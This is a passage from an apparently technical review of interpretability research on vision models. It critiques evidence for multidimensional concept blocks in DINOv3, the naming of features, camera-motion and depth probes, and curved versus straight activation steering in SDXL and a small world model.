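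Two blocks stood out, and both were active on every model. One tracks luminance, the amount of sunlight that reaches the object, and the other tracks the amount of cast shadow in the image. The researchers plotted the luminance block's norm against azimuth, with one curve per elevation, and the norm followed the true luminance at every elevation. They also say that the norm shows where the lit and shaded regions are, and that the block's internal coordinate orders patches by illumination. They give no correlation or other measure of how closely the norm matches the true luminance, and they compare only the luminance block with true values.

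DINOv3 learned from images without labels, yet part of its activations changes with the lighting in much the same way for a cow and a teapot. It is harder to tell whether describing this part requires more than one direction.

### Three suns that light a wall equally

The linear representation hypothesis predicts the match between luminance and a block's norm just as well, because both are single numbers and one direction is enough to link them. Suppose DINOv3 adds L·v to an activation, where L is the luminance and v is a fixed direction of length one. A block whose subspace contains v will have a norm that rises with L, even if its other two dimensions encode nothing. An SAE atom that points along v would produce the same curves. The hypothesis also predicts the match with the internal coordinate, because one dimension is enough to put patches in order.

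A lighting manifold would have to record something that luminance leaves out, such as where the light comes from. The brightness of a matte surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the light. For a vertical wall that faces azimuth 0, under a sun of strength 1, this gives

brightness = cos(elevation) × cos(azimuth).

| Sun's elevation and azimuth | Brightness of the wall | Direction to the sun (in front of the wall, sideways, up) | Shadow of a one-metre pole in front of the wall |
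|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, 0° | 0.5 | (0.50, 0, 0.87) | 0.58 m, straight towards the wall |
| 30°, about 55° | 0.5 | (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) | 1.73 m, slanting to one side |
| 30°, about −55° | 0.5 | (0.50, −0.71, 0.50) | 1.73 m, slanting to the other side |

The wall is equally bright in all three cases, but the shadows differ, so the image contains enough information to tell the suns apart. A block that stored only the wall's luminance would give the same code each time and would need further coordinates to distinguish the suns.

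The possible positions of the sun form a hemisphere, which has two coordinates and spans three dimensions, so a three-dimensional block can represent them. If the block encoded only the unit vector s pointing to the sun, its norm would be constant. If it encoded s + c, where c is a constant offset, its squared norm would be 1 + ‖c‖² + 2c·s, which rises with the brightness of a surface facing along c. A norm that tracks luminance is therefore compatible with a hemisphere as well as with a single line.

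Only the block's internal coordinates could distinguish between the two. A researcher could fit a linear map from the block's three coordinates to the direction to the sun on some of the models, test it on the others, and compare its predictions with those made from the norm alone. The sideways component would be the most informative, because the wall is equally bright with the sun on its left or its right. Fel and colleagues report no test of this kind. Their ranking used each block's whole contribution, not just its norm, but they don't say whether two sun positions that give equal luminance produce different coordinates.

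The name "luminance" is ambiguous in another way. The brightness of a matte surface in an image depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. A surface that reflects 90 percent of the light looks the same under half-strength light as one that reflects 45 percent does under full-strength light. The twelve models vary the shape of the object, but the researchers don't report varying its colour or material. The block could therefore respond to bright pixels, whether the lighting or the surface makes them bright. Repainting a model while keeping the sun fixed would settle whether it does.

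### Two blocks out of thousands

The researchers don't give the size of the dictionary they searched, but the dictionaries in their DINOv3 sweep had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. With so many candidates, some will match almost any pattern by luck. If the renderings amounted to only ten independent lighting conditions, the best of 32,768 unrelated blocks would typically reach a correlation of about 0.94 with luminance. With ten independent conditions for each of twelve models, that figure would fall to about 0.36. Requiring a block to respond consistently across objects is therefore valuable, because it makes luck an unlikely explanation for a close match on all twelve.

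Selection can still make the chosen blocks look better than they are. The usual remedy is to choose the blocks using half of the objects and measure the match on the other half, but Fel and colleagues report no results on held-out objects. They also don't report what share of the activations' total response to lighting is in the two blocks. For the curve block in InceptionV1, the published harmonics imply an upper limit of 74 percent on the corresponding share. Without a similar figure for DINOv3, we can't rule out that the response to lighting is spread over many more blocks that ranked slightly lower.

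Fel and colleagues write that an SAE would split lighting into many isolated directions, "one per region and intensity". They report no SAE results on the renderings, although they had trained single-direction featurizers on DINOv3 and could have ranked their atoms the same way. The prediction about intensity is also doubtful. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stopped tiling a circle once its points varied in strength. Luminance may be a kind of strength, in which case one atom could cover the whole range from dim to bright.

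Finally, the experiment includes no intervention. The featurizer works on the final layer, so changing the block could not affect any later layer of DINOv3. A researcher would have to change the block and measure the effect on a system trained on top of DINOv3, such as a depth estimator.

### Shadows and registers in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* provides some evidence of how an SAE divides up lighting in DINOv2, reporting separate atoms for shadows and for scene-wide illumination. Fel and colleagues found the shadow atoms by measuring how the atoms that matter most for depth estimation responded when they altered the images in five ways.

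| Alteration | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Local median blur | Suppress shadows |
| Blur over the whole image | Remove fine detail |
| High-pass filter | Emphasise geometric patterns |
| Soft edge enhancement | Keep contours |
| Geometric warping | Distort perspective |

Each atom therefore had a profile of five numbers. The researchers plotted the profiles with UMAP and saw three clusters. Atoms in the shadow cluster responded mainly to the median blur, those in the texture cluster to both kinds of blur, and those in the perspective cluster to the warping and the high-pass filter.

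The median blur is an imprecise test for shadows. It replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so it removes a thin branch as readily as a thin shadow and leaves the interior of a broad shadow almost unchanged. The researchers also looked at the images that activate each cluster, so the label "shadow" rests partly on their judgement. The Blender experiment is a much cleaner test because only the sun moves.

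They found the illumination atoms, which are active only on registers, by measuring where in the input each atom is active. They averaged each atom's activity at every position over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the result. An atom equally active at all 261 positions, including the class token and the registers, has an entropy of ln 261, or about 5.6. An atom equally active on the four registers only has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. Most atoms had high entropy. One atom was active only on the class token, and hundreds were active only on registers.

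These register atoms seemed to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as illumination, motion blur, lens distortion, artistic style and caustics (the bright patterns that water or glass casts on a surface). The researchers chose these labels by looking at example images and didn't vary the lighting in a controlled way.

The featurizer in the DINOv3 experiment learned only from patch activations, so it could not find anything the model stores elsewhere, such as in the registers. Luminance varies from patch to patch, but the sun's direction is the same for the whole scene, so the registers would be a natural place to store it. Even if the luminance block turned out to be one-dimensional, DINOv3 could still represent the sun's direction in several dimensions outside the patches.

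### Camera motion

A camera's position and orientation are also measurable physical variables. *SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare linear and nonlinear read-outs. The lighting experiment did not include this comparison. The *SeeSE3* videos show static rooms, so the camera's view depends only on three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. Mathematicians call the set of all changes in position and orientation SE(3). Each video frame gives one feature vector, so the vectors from one room should form a set with at most six dimensions.

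Chen and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of this set in two ways. The TwoNN method compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with D dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/D) times as far away as the first. That is twice as far on a line, but only 12 percent further in six dimensions. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) uses a larger group of neighbours. Chen and colleagues also fitted a single linear map that predicts the camera's movement between two frames from the difference in their features.

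| Features | Dimension (TwoNN) | Dimension (MLE) | R² of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 5.01 | 4.03 | −5.29 |
| CroCo (trained to complete one view from another) | 7.66 | 5.92 | −0.42 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 9.15 | 6.41 | −0.28 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 10.76 | 7.88 | −0.26 |
| DUSt3R (3D reconstruction) | 7.16 | 4.40 | −0.22 |
| VGGT (3D reconstruction) | 7.74 | 5.36 | −0.09 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (self-supervised on video) | 9.55 | 5.13 | 0.09 |

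The dimension estimates are weak evidence of how a model represents movement. Even raw pixels give an estimate fairly close to six, because almost any smooth function of six numbers produces a set with about six dimensions. A smooth function can't add dimensions, so noise in the frames or errors in the method must have inflated the estimates of 9 to 11. Chen and colleagues consider the test too easy to separate the models. A similar test on the renderings would be equally uninformative, since the sun's position has two coordinates and most models that respond to it smoothly would produce a two-dimensional set.

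The linear map failed for every model. Only V-JEPA had an R² above 0, which is the score for always guessing the average movement. Chen and colleagues conclude that no model has an easily linearized subspace for camera motion. They then trained a small neural network, the Poincaré adapter, to transform each frame's features before the subtraction. This raised R² for DINOv2 to about 0.65, averaged over three rooms. For raw pixels, R² stayed far below zero, so the adapter depends on structure that the model has learned. They interpret the adapter as flattening a curved set of features.

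The figure of 0.65 comes from unusually favourable rooms. Over 707 scenes from the same dataset, ScanNet, the best score for DINOv2 was 0.67, but only 31 percent of the scenes scored above zero and 3 percent above 0.3. A smaller dataset with more accurate camera positions and denser frames did better, with half of its ten rooms above 0.3. Adapters transferred to new rooms to some extent. One trained on 200 rooms had a positive score in half of 31 unseen rooms, compared with about 18 percent for training on five rooms.

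The linear map's failure doesn't prove curvature either, because the map has to predict movement from the camera's own viewpoint. A step north is a step forward for a camera facing north, but a step to the left for one facing east. If a model stored position along three straight directions, the step would change the features in the same way in both cases, so no fixed map could predict both movements. Predicting the camera's absolute position and orientation would avoid this problem, but when the researchers tried it on DINOv2 with a nonlinear network, R² was −1.75.

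The results also varied between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained 25 versions of DINOv2 from scratch on frames from a single video, and the adapter's R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Four runs with identical settings ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. The training sets were small, but the spread is a reason to repeat the lighting experiment on other models, since both of its blocks come from one network.

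### Depth in a few dozen directions

Depth, unlike camera motion, is easy to read from DINOv2 with a linear probe. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with two other self-supervised transformers, MAE and iBOT. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and iBOT combines that idea with the student-and-teacher training of DINOv2. The researchers froze the large version of each model, joined the features from several layers, and trained three kinds of decoder to estimate depth in indoor photographs. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

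| Model | Linear probe | Small nonlinear network, one patch at a time | Decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

For DINOv2, the linear probe comes within about three percentage points of the most powerful decoder, so depth needs little of the nonlinear decoding that camera motion seems to need. MAE's larger gap suggests that its depth information is harder to decode and partly spread across patches.

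The researchers then asked how many directions the linear probe relies on. They applied singular value decomposition to the probe's weights to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the probe weights them. They kept only the part of the features along the top k directions and reran the probe without retraining it. With 32 directions, MAE kept more than 98 percent of its linear score. DINOv2 needed at least 64 for its score to level off, although eight were enough for a recognisable room layout. When they kept k random directions, or everything except the top k, the score fell below 18 percent.

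The count of 64 describes one trained depth probe, which can combine any cues that help it, including shadows, perspective and texture. It doesn't show that depth is a 64-dimensional concept, because 64 unrelated single directions would give the same result as one 64-dimensional region.

The controls are also weaker than they look. A frozen probe reads the features only through its weights, so removing the directions with the largest weights will damage its output even if the remaining directions contain the same information. Keeping 64 random directions out of the 4,096 in the joined features preserves only about 1.6 percent of the variance on average, which would severely damage the output of almost any probe. The researchers would have to train a new probe on the directions left after removing the top ones to find out whether they still contain depth information.

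The lighting experiment leaves open whether a depth probe uses DINOv3's shadow block as a depth cue, as the shadow atoms in DINOv2 suggest. A researcher could test this with a similar intervention, by removing the block's contribution from the activations, running a frozen depth probe, and comparing how much the depth estimates worsen with the effect of removing a random block of the same size and strength. Layers before the final one would also be worth searching for the direction of the sun. Zhou and colleagues found that geometric information in DINOv2 peaks in the middle layers and weakens towards the end, as information about object categories improves, and DINOv3 may behave similarly.

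## Naming a concept that varies inside

Fel and colleagues could name DINOv3's luminance block because they could compare it with a quantity from the renderer. For most blocks, researchers have only images. They can name an SAE atom with just a word for what its strongest patches share, but for a block they need to describe both what its patches have in common and how they differ.

### Colouring patches by their place in a block

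Fel and colleagues visualise both a block's norm and its coordinates along the principal components of its contributions. A heatmap of the norm over an image shows where the concept is present, as a heatmap of an SAE atom would. To show how the concept varies, they colour each patch using its first three coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours are therefore close together inside the block, at least along these three axes.

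The arch and hand blocks in the table come from the blog post by Fel and colleagues, and the third comes from their paper.

| Block | Where the norm is high | What changes with the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | Arches, for example in viaducts and church arcades | From the bottom of the arch to the top |
| Hand | Hands holding an object | From the wrist to the fingertips |
| Cabbage and cauliflower | Both vegetables | From leaf to floret |

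An SAE label corresponds only to the middle column. The last column is harder to verify. DINOv2's final activations are known to contain each patch's position in the image. If DINOv3's do too, the arch block may partly track height in the photograph, since the bottom of an arch appears lower than its top. Cropping the photographs so that the tops of arches fall in the lower half would test this. Position is less of a concern for the hand block, because hands point in all directions. In a video of a wolf, the variation inside the five strongest blocks followed the tail, ears, face and legs, which also counts against a pure position effect if those parts moved around the frame.

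The two readings also overlap, because the coordinates in a Grassmannian block have the same norm as the code. Suppose one patch has coordinates (3, 4, 0) and another has (1.5, 2, 0). They have the same direction but norms of 5 and 2.5, and could show the same part of an arch, once clearly and once faintly. The colouring would still give them different colours. Dividing the coordinates by the norm would remove this effect, but only if a concept keeps its direction as it fades.

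### Why the coordinates have no natural names

A trained block's axes are arbitrary. Principal components order the block's variation by size rather than meaning, so a single component can mix properties that a person would name separately.

Suppose that the cabbage and cauliflower block stored greenness and leafiness along two perpendicular directions, with equal variance along each. Cabbage leaves are green and florets are pale, so the two properties would be correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the first principal component would be an equal mixture of greenness and leafiness and would account for 75 percent of the variance. The second would be the difference between them. Neither component would have a simple name, even though the greenness and leafiness directions do.

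If the properties have equal variances, any positive correlation, however weak, gives the same mixed axes, and a correlation of zero gives no preferred axes. Principal components recover the nameable directions only if the properties are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts. Both conditions depend on the photographs as well as the model. Adding pictures of purple cabbages could change the axes, and therefore the colours, without any change to DINOv3 or the featurizer.

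No choice of axes would help with the circle of curve orientations, because a person would name the angle, which is not a straight axis in the plane.

One way around the problem is to choose a measurable property, such as the average colour of a patch, and find the direction in the block that best predicts it. This names an axis, but only for properties someone has thought of. Another way is to label regions instead of axes. If one region of the block contains leaves and another contains florets, rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between them.

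### Making images for chosen points

Feature visualization can label places within a concept's region. It starts from an image of noise and adjusts it until the network's activation matches a target. Fel and colleagues use a version called MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a level typical of photographs and adjusts only the phase. They choose targets along paths through the cloud of a block's real contributions and make one image for each target.

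The images change gradually from leaves to florets along a path through the cabbage and cauliflower block. Fel and colleagues show similar sequences for blocks that respond to animal fur, boats, cords, bedding, foliage and manufactured textures.

Gradual change is weak evidence that a block holds one concept. Neighbouring targets are nearly identical, so neighbouring images tend to look alike on almost any path. A path from boats to bedding might look just as smooth, and Fel and colleagues report no such comparison. The photographs they place beside the synthetic images are more informative, because they show which real patches fall in each part of the block.

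### Whether cabbage and cauliflower are one concept

Outside standards disagree about this pair. Botanists class cabbage and cauliflower as forms of one species, while ImageNet has a separate category for each.

The featurizer could also have grouped the concepts for reasons unrelated to meaning. If two concepts never occur on the same patch, describing either one takes one active block, whether or not they share a block. Sharing therefore doesn't reduce sparsity, and it frees a block for something else. Such mergers happened in Jerpelea's synthetic tests.

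The test by Engels and colleagues is one way to decide whether cabbage and cauliflower are one concept or two. If they were separate concepts that never occur together, their contributions would form two arms with empty space between them, and the test would count the block as a mixture. A continuous band between them would favour a single concept. But the band would need checking, because a patch on the border between a cabbage and a cauliflower could also fall between the arms.

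A simpler check is to average the contributions for each vegetable and measure the angle between the two averages. If they are close to perpendicular, the block probably just contains two separate concepts. A small angle would mean the vegetables share a component, which could deserve its own name.

The leaves around a cauliflower would be especially useful for testing the label "cabbage to cauliflower". If their patches fall among the florets, the block distinguishes the two vegetables, but if they fall among the cabbage leaves, it distinguishes leaf from floret and the label is wrong. Researchers could also retrain the featurizer with different starting points and a wider dictionary. If the pair often ended up in separate blocks, the grouping would reflect the training settings more than DINOv3.

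Fel and colleagues report none of these tests. Without them, the block is evidence that one small subspace can represent both vegetables, but not that the model treats the two as versions of one thing.

### Single blocks as class detectors

Fel and colleagues do offer some quantitative evidence that blocks correspond to cleaner concepts. They measured how well a single block can detect each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the F1 score. If p is the share of flagged images that belong to the class and r is the share of the class that the detector flags, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r). For each class and block, they did the following:

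1. They took the patches where the block was active, labelled them by the class of their image, and used logistic regression to fit a direction inside the block that separates this class from the others.
2. They scored each image by the largest reading along that direction on any of its 196 patches.
3. They set the cutoff that gave the highest F1.

They then kept the best block for each class. For the SAE, they used each atom's strength instead of a fitted direction. Blocks had a higher F1 than single atoms at every level of sparsity, and the gap widened as the blocks got larger.

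The fitted direction gives blocks an advantage that has little to do with naming. Suppose a block is active only on 50 images of cabbage and 50 of cauliflower, and it represents the two vegetables along perpendicular axes. Using the block's norm to detect cabbage gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.67. A direction fitted with the class labels can separate the vegetables perfectly, which raises F1 to 1, but the block might still contain two unrelated concepts.

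Larger blocks also give the search more directions to choose from. At the dictionary width Fel and colleagues used, 32,768 blocks of four dimensions contain 131,072 directions and all combinations of directions within each block, while the SAE has 32,768 atoms. A fairer comparison would take an SAE with 131,072 atoms, group them randomly in fours, and fit a direction inside each group in the same way. If the random groups did as well as the blocks, the blocks' higher F1 would come from the larger choice of directions.

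The test also doesn't match the claim, because each detector uses only a single direction in its block. A high F1 shows that the block contains a direction that detects a class well, but it doesn't test whether a person could name the rest of the block.

### Smoother maps

The other result prompted the search for lighting blocks. With 64 active units, activation maps were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. Fel and colleagues scaled each map so that its squared values added up to 1, then measured its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring patches. The maps for blocks were also smoother when measured with squared differences.

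A factor of five in total variation is large, as much as the difference between scattered patches and a single square. If a concept is equally active on 25 isolated patches, each has a value of 0.2 and differs by 0.2 from its four neighbours, so the total variation is 20. If the same patches form a square, only its edge contributes, and the total is 4. Maps that cover one connected area should be easier for a person to interpret than scattered dots.

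But the comparison uses the norm for blocks and the size of a single number for SAE atoms, and taking a norm can smooth a map by itself. Consider three neighbouring patches with codes (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The norm is about 1 on all three, while one coordinate falls from 1 to 0 and the other rises from 0 to 1. If the patches run along an arch, a good block should produce this steady norm, but so would a block that had pooled two unrelated concepts found in adjacent parts of an object. Here too, randomly grouped SAE atoms would make a useful control.

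### Labels for a piece of a manifold

Another reason to name blocks is that labeling directions one at a time can hide the concept they share. If an SAE has tiled the arch manifold, a researcher might label its atoms "stone pillar", "curved masonry" and "top of an opening". Each label could be accurate, but the list would not show that the atoms describe positions along the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues warn that such atoms can seem meaningless or suggest a false meaning when inspected separately.

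Researchers usually label an atom by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Those images come from the middle of the atom's piece of the concept, so the label tends to be too narrow. Weaker activations near the edges, where the next atom takes over, then look like mistakes.

Labels will also fail to carry over from one SAE to another if the two training runs tile the same manifold at different positions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason dictionaries are unstable, but they don't measure how much of the instability it explains, and their evidence of tiling in a real model comes from Llama, a language model.

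Naming blocks would solve part of this problem, because a researcher can check directly whether two blocks with different axes span the same subspace. However, Jerpelea found that the number of blocks covering a manifold could vary between runs, so block labels may not be stable either.

The alternative is to group an SAE's atoms after training. In tests on Llama's manifolds for days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shape best by projecting activations onto the subspace that a group of atoms spans. Using the atoms' strengths as coordinates worked less well. A researcher who has found the right group can therefore read it much like a block.

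### Automatic labels

A dictionary with thousands of units is too large to label by hand. Several recent methods label visual features automatically, but only one direction at a time.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which combine a vision encoder with a language model. They fed the encoder a blank white image, added one SAE atom's direction to its activations, and asked the language model what it saw. They compared this with the standard approach of showing the model the five images that activate the atom most.

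One of their measures used a second model to generate images from each label, then estimated the chance that such an image activates the atom more strongly than a random photograph does. For Gemma 3, the estimate was 68 percent for labels from the blank image and 79 percent for labels from the top images with the active areas highlighted. Combining the two methods raised it to 84 percent.

Labels based on an atom's top images can mistake a background feature for an animal. For one atom, the top images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to a description of branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 atoms on which the two methods' scores differed most. In InternVL3, 42 percent of these atoms were labeled as background features from the blank image but as animals from highlighted top images. This figure overstates how common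 the error is, because these were extreme cases and the blank-image labels served as the reference. Anyone who names a block by looking at its strongest patches could still make the same error.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead used a model that represents words and images in the same space, so it could run 98,619 words through the model and name each feature after the words that activated it most. For most features, these words agreed well with the images that most activated them.

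Both methods could be extended to regions. A researcher could add several points from one block to the blank image and collect a description of each. In a model that handles words, "cabbage" and "cauliflower" would have their own coordinates and could serve as landmarks. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so it would need another model to supply the words.

Ferrando and colleagues used automatic scores to judge their labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also asked people to judge theirs. For their automatic score, a language model reads captions of image patches, along with an atom's activation on each, and proposes a label. It then uses the label to predict the atom's activation on patches from other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

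In the survey, 16 people did the same two tasks for two atoms, which responded to branches and water. Across the 14 usable images, the model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to strong.

The wider results of Chiaburu and colleagues suggest caution about F1 and smoothness, because a measure that sounds related to interpretability may not predict whether anyone can label a feature usefully. They trained 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. Every SAE explained at least 89 percent of the variance, but the average label score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the low scores may be due to poor captions. None of the standard measures they tried, including sparsity and overlap between atoms, correlated strongly with the label score.

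Their prediction test would suit blocks well. One group would receive a two-part label, such as "arch, from bottom to top", and predict the norm and position for new patches. A second group would receive labels of the same total length for the best-matching SAE atoms and predict those atoms' strengths. Fel and colleagues have not tested their labels with people, so "arch" and "hand" are still the researchers' own descriptions of what they saw.

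## Controlling image generation by moving within a region

If a label such as "arch, from bottom to top" is right, changing the block's coordinates while a model runs should change that property in the output. Researchers call this steering. DINOv3 doesn't produce images, so Fel and colleagues tested steering on the image generator SDXL.

Steering with a single direction means adding a scaled vector s·v to the activation, while steering within a region means choosing a target point and usually a path to it. The case for choosing the path carefully depends on the region being curved.

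### What lies halfway between two curves

If curve orientations lie on a unit circle, the midpoint of the straight line between 0 and 120 degrees is cos 60° = 0.5 from the centre. Every real orientation is at distance 1, so the midpoint matches none of them. It still lies in the direction of 60 degrees, so a researcher could reach that orientation by doubling the midpoint's distance from the centre.

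Rescaling doesn't work for the curve block in InceptionV1, where orientation also has higher harmonics. At the midpoint of the straight line, harmonic ω equals its value for a real curve oriented at 60 degrees multiplied by cos(60° × ω). The factors for the first three harmonics are 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the second and third have the wrong sign, and changing the vector's length can't correct that.

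The table uses the published shares of the first four harmonics and assumes circular loops in perpendicular planes. Distances are squared, in units where the block's total variance is 1.

| Angle between the two curves | Length of the midpoint on a plain circle | Curve block: distance from the real halfway curve | Curve block: distance from either endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
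| 60° | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.44 | 0.71 |

A straight path between the activations for two curves is almost exact when their orientations differ by 20 degrees. When they differ by 120 degrees, the path's midpoint is closer to both endpoints than to the activation for the curve halfway between them. A curve at 0 degrees excites one group of neurons, and a curve at 120 degrees excites another. Averaging the two activations leaves both groups half active and the neurons for 60 degrees nearly inactive, so later layers receive something like two faint curves at once instead of one curve at 60 degrees.

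### Setting a block in SDXL

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on SDXL and looked for blocks that control a recognisable concept. Their first experiment used a block for pretzels:

1. They prompted SDXL for an image of a pretzel.
2. They picked a point in the block that real activations had reached.
3. They ran four steps of diffusion with the block fixed at that point.
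4. They repeated this for other points and compared the images.

The simplest way to move within the region is to replace the activation x with x − m + m*, where m is the block's current contribution and m* is the chosen one. This leaves everything outside the block unchanged. Different points in the region produced images of different pretzels, and the researchers use these images to interpret the parts of the block.

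In a second experiment, the researchers visited the points in order. They fitted a Kohonen map to each of the blocks for hats, men and coffee at layer down.2.1. A Kohonen map is a grid of nodes, each with a fixed place in the grid and a movable position in the block. For each data point, the algorithm finds the closest node and moves it and its neighbours in the grid a little towards the point. After many repetitions, the nodes spread through the data while neighbours in the grid stay close together. The researchers then set the block to each node's position in turn and generated an image.

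Neighbouring nodes produced similar hats, men or cups of coffee, but the rows and columns of the grid had no clear meaning. Interpretable axes would not have implied two concepts with a direction each, as Fel and colleagues claim they would, because a curved surface can also have meaningful coordinates. The sun's azimuth and elevation, for example, describe a hemisphere. A more ordinary explanation for the unclear rows and columns is that the algorithm receives no labels, so nothing aligns its grid with properties that people would name. The grid also has only two dimensions, while the block may vary along more.

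### What the SDXL images leave untested

The evidence is the images themselves. Fel and colleagues report no measure of image quality and no success rate, such as how often the output is still recognisably a pretzel. They write that SAE directions fail to capture the curved variation inside a block, but they don't steer SDXL with an SAE or compare curved and straight paths through the same block.

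That last comparison matters most for the claim about geometry. The researchers say that the activations in a block form a curved manifold, and they show the pretzel block with UMAP. UMAP can bend a flat cloud of points, so its plots are poor evidence of curvature. The fit of a Kohonen map doesn't establish curvature either, because the map can also fit a flat cloud well. If straight paths through the block gave equally good hats, the experiment would support using a subspace but provide little evidence of a curved manifold.

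The paper also doesn't measure whether the steered activations stay close to natural ones, saying that this could be computed but is "evident from our assumption". There are two reasons to check this. First, the nodes of a Kohonen map aren't real activations. If the data form a ring, some nodes can end up in the hole because their neighbours pull them from both sides. Second, a natural value for one block may be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. For example, the coordinates of a large soft pretzel may never occur together with the other blocks that are active for a bag of small hard pretzels.

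Realistic images don't settle the matter. A diffusion model is built to turn poor images into realistic ones, so any steps that run after the intervention could repair some of the damage. Gradual change between neighbouring images is weak evidence, as it was in the feature visualizations of the cabbage and cauliflower block. The prompt also already specifies a pretzel, so the intervention only has to vary it.

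A useful control would keep the prompt and starting noise fixed and make changes of the same size in a randomly chosen block. If those changes also produced varied pretzels, the variety would not be specific to the pretzel block.

### A car on a curved path

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison between straight and curved paths, using a much smaller model. This is a world model, meaning that it predicts what will happen next in an environment. It was trained on Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Given a frame of the game and an action (push left, push right or do nothing), the model predicts the next frame.

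Its encoder compresses each 128-by-128-pixel frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines these with the action and its memory of earlier frames, and a decoder draws the change from the current frame to the next.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the game 100 times and recorded the encoder's activations and the car's true position. They divided the positions into 100 bins, averaged the activations in each bin and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve nearly closes on itself because the encoder produces similar activations for the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other.

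They then moved the activation in 20 steps from a position near the bottom of the valley (−0.4) to one near the goal (0.4). Along the straight path, the decoder drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. Along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. We would expect this if the midpoint of the straight path resembles both endpoints more than it resembles the position between them.

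The paper describes both methods as following a shortest path, but they measure distance differently. On the circle from earlier, the arc from 0 to 120 degrees is 2.09 long and the straight line is 1.73. The arc therefore counts as shorter if distance through empty space is weighted over 21 percent more heavily than distance through space that contains real activations.

Their distance measurements look very strong:

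| Measurement | Straight | Curved |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between distances in activation space and distances in behaviour | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Average distance of the path from the fitted curve | 2.22 | 0.20 |

In a further test, they adjusted the straight path until its behaviour matched that of a natural movement. The adjusted path was 0.29 from the fitted curve on average, and it was closer to the curve than the straight path was for all 30 pairs of positions.

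However, the researchers computed "behaviour" from the model's activations, not from the frames it draws. They gave each position a probability based on the distance between the activation and points on the fitted curve, with closer points receiving higher probabilities. Both columns of the comparison therefore depend on the same curve. In the backwards test, the target is effectively a list of relative distances to 128 known points in a 64-dimensional space, which is normally enough to determine a location. Recovering the curve shows that the optimisation worked, but it reveals little about the network.

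The decoded frames are better evidence, because fitting the curve did not involve the decoder. But Wurgaft and colleagues show them for only one pair of positions and judge them by eye. They could have located the car in each frame and measured how far it was from the intended position.

The experiment also shows that a linear probe can predict a concept accurately even when moving the activations in a straight line is a poor way to control it. A probe predicted the car's position from the same activations with an R² of about 0.95. This can happen when the activations lie on a helix. The helix's height rises steadily from one end to the other, so a single direction gives the position along it, but a straight line between two points on the helix leaves the curve.

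Wurgaft and colleagues ran similar tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Curved paths kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than straight paths did, although the straight method replaced the whole activation and the curved method replaced only its 64 main components. In both the Llama and Mountain Car tests, the researchers knew the concept's value for every input, so they could give the fitted curve meaningful coordinates, but nobody has such values for hats in SDXL.

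### When a straight push should be enough

Moving in a straight line from a point on a curved region causes an error that grows with the length of the move and the sharpness of the curve. For example, a move of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius r ends √(r² + s²) from the centre. When s is small compared with r, that is about s²/(2r) outside the circle, so halving the move cuts the error to a quarter, and doubling the radius halves it.

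In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations to test how curvature affects steering. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere and varied its radius from 100 to 0.5. A push of length 1 would miss the surface by 0.005 at radius 100 and by 0.62 at radius 0.5. They compared linear steering with a method that adds products of coordinates, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, to each activation's coordinates. The method makes a straight move in this larger space, then finds an ordinary activation that approximately matches the result. Without the products, it reduces to linear steering.

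The nonlinear method's advantage grew with curvature. On spheres with a radius below about 1, its results were roughly three times closer to the data. The method may do better on spheres than on other shapes, since the equation of a sphere consists of squared coordinates. Raval and colleagues also report better results than linear steering on two small language models, but they did not study vision models.

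The easiest thing to control with a single direction is how strongly a concept is present. If the concept keeps its place within a region as it grows stronger, its contribution moves along a ray from the origin, so steering in a straight line is exactly right. In a blank-image experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, a language model could often describe the SAE direction they had added, which is evidence that this works in vision models. Wurgaft and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues in which linear steering had the expected steady effect on concepts that fit the linear hypothesis.

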